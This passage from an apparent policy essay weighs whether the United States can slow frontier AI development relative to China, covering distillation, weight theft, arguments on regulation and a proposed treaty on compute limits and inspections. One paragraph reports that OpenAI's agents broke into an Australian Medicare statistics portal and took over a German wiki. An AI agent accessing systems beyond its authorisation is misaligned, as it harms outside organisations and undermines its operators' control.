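If the United States kept to two-thirds speed, its lead would last 21 months in the first case and 42 in the second. These figures assume that China responds immediately. Chinese companies could keep learning from existing American models for some months, so they would slow down later. They would also have less to copy as the gap narrowed, which would slow them more near the end. Nobody has measured d directly. Estimates of how many months China has gained from distillation don't show how China would behave if new American models came out more slowly.

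ChinaTalk also considers a rule that would make companies test new models for longer before releasing them. If distillation and other ways of learning from released American models speed China up by about six months, delaying releases by another six months would deprive it of about six months of new models to learn from. The true gap between American and Chinese models might stay the same or even widen. But American laboratories would keep improving their models at full speed in private, so the rule would help preserve their lead without slowing the technology.

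American companies would lose some revenue under either approach, although ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors. Parrack suggests that pacing might not slow a company down at all, because one that rushes may have to stop when something goes wrong. OpenAI's agents got into an Australian Medicare statistics portal and took over a German software wiki, among other places, and the company had to notify more than 100 organisations. But incidents at one company in one year are weak evidence, and a slower company could still have them.

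His argument about theft is stronger. If China stole the weights of the best American model, it could wipe out much of the American lead overnight, however fast the Americans had been working. A company that spends months on security may protect more of its lead than it loses to the delay. Anthropic gave the same reason for its six-week delay.

Lifland agrees that the United States has room to slow down but thinks its lead is much too short to make superintelligent AI safe with high confidence, which he expects to take many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume research, going as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China as well. In the race model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a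 leader can give up some of its lead in exchange for safety, but it can use each month of lead only once. Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how many months the United States will need.

### Whether any lead would feel large enough

Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, argues that Americans' willingness to slow AI development depends on more than the size of the US lead. They also worry about China's advantages in other areas and treat each one as a reason not to slow down. Many of these advantages are smaller or less relevant than they appear.

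China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power cannot replace missing chips. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, despite fears that talented researchers are returning to China. China's advantage in data is also doubtful, because laboratories in both countries train their models mostly on the same, largely Western internet.

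People in Washington told Qian that stricter controls on China would make them more comfortable with pacing. But the United States could also extend its lead over China by developing AI faster, possibly through recursive self-improvement, which pacing is supposed to prevent. If the government keeps accelerating until it feels safe enough to slow down, it may never do so.

Qian's evidence that no lead will ever be enough comes from conversations and Washington's policy choices, so it is suggestive but not conclusive. The missile race of the late 1950s shows that fear can drive a state that is already ahead. But officials also have a reasonable motive to want a margin, because they can't see what Chinese laboratories keep private. Congress could address some of this uncertainty by setting a threshold in advance, such as relaxing the limits if independent tests show a lead of less than three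 months. Officials would then have to argue about the tests instead of a general sense of danger.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues against what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country becomes safer by removing AI safeguards to stay ahead. He says that leads in AI disappear within months, so a country gains little by giving up its safeguards. He also argues that clear rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty, and that unregulated AI makes propaganda and biological weapons more available to a country's enemies.

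His point about short leads can also be used against a slowdown. If a lead lasts only months, a government gains little by sacrificing safety for it, but it also can't slow down for long without losing it. He cites a gap in performance that fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months, but this does not show that the lead in time was disappearing too. His argument about security is better, because an American model that helps someone make a weapon is dangerous to Americans whether or not China is behind. That argument supports strict rules on the release and security of models more directly than it supports slower research.

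### Cheating and the proposed treaty

Critics of an agreement with China say that China would cheat, as the Soviet Union did on biological weapons. The damage would depend on how long the cheating went unnoticed. Suppose the United States leads by seven months and both countries agree to work at half speed. If China secretly returned to full speed, it would gain half a month every month and would need 14 months to catch up. If American intelligence noticed after six months, China would have gained three months. An agreement can therefore survive imperfect monitoring while the United States leads, but the same delay would be more dangerous if the two countries were level.

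*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out a treaty led by the United States and China. It is one of the deals Lifland would like the two governments to negotiate. The treaty would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Governments would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a registered facility, where inspectors could check how it was being used.

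The treaty would also restrict research. Better methods let developers build a more capable model with the same compute, so a fixed limit on training would become less effective each year if research continued. Scher and colleagues would therefore prohibit work that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify, but would let people continue to use today's AI.

Chips are the easier part to verify. Few companies can make advanced ones, large data centres are visible and use a lot of power, and inspectors could compare sales records with the chips they find. But inspections could still expose military or commercial secrets unrelated to the treaty, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. Inspectors might be able to use devices that measure how much training the chips do without revealing the data. Governments would need to trust those devices, much as the negotiators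 of the 1987 missile treaty had to trust a sensor at a factory gate.

Research is much harder to watch, because a small team can work out a better training method on paper and test it on a few chips. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews with researchers, whistleblower protections and ordinary intelligence work. These might expose a large secret programme, because many people would have to keep quiet about it, but they could easily miss a small one. A ban on publishing such research would also meet the constitutional objections that American officials faced over cryptography.

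Scher and colleagues think the treaty could work technically if governments adopted it immediately, but they admit the political will does not exist and that progress in AI could make the treaty less effective. The United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue, set up a safety channel, draw up joint guardrails and keep people involved in military decisions, but have not announced any limit on research or training.
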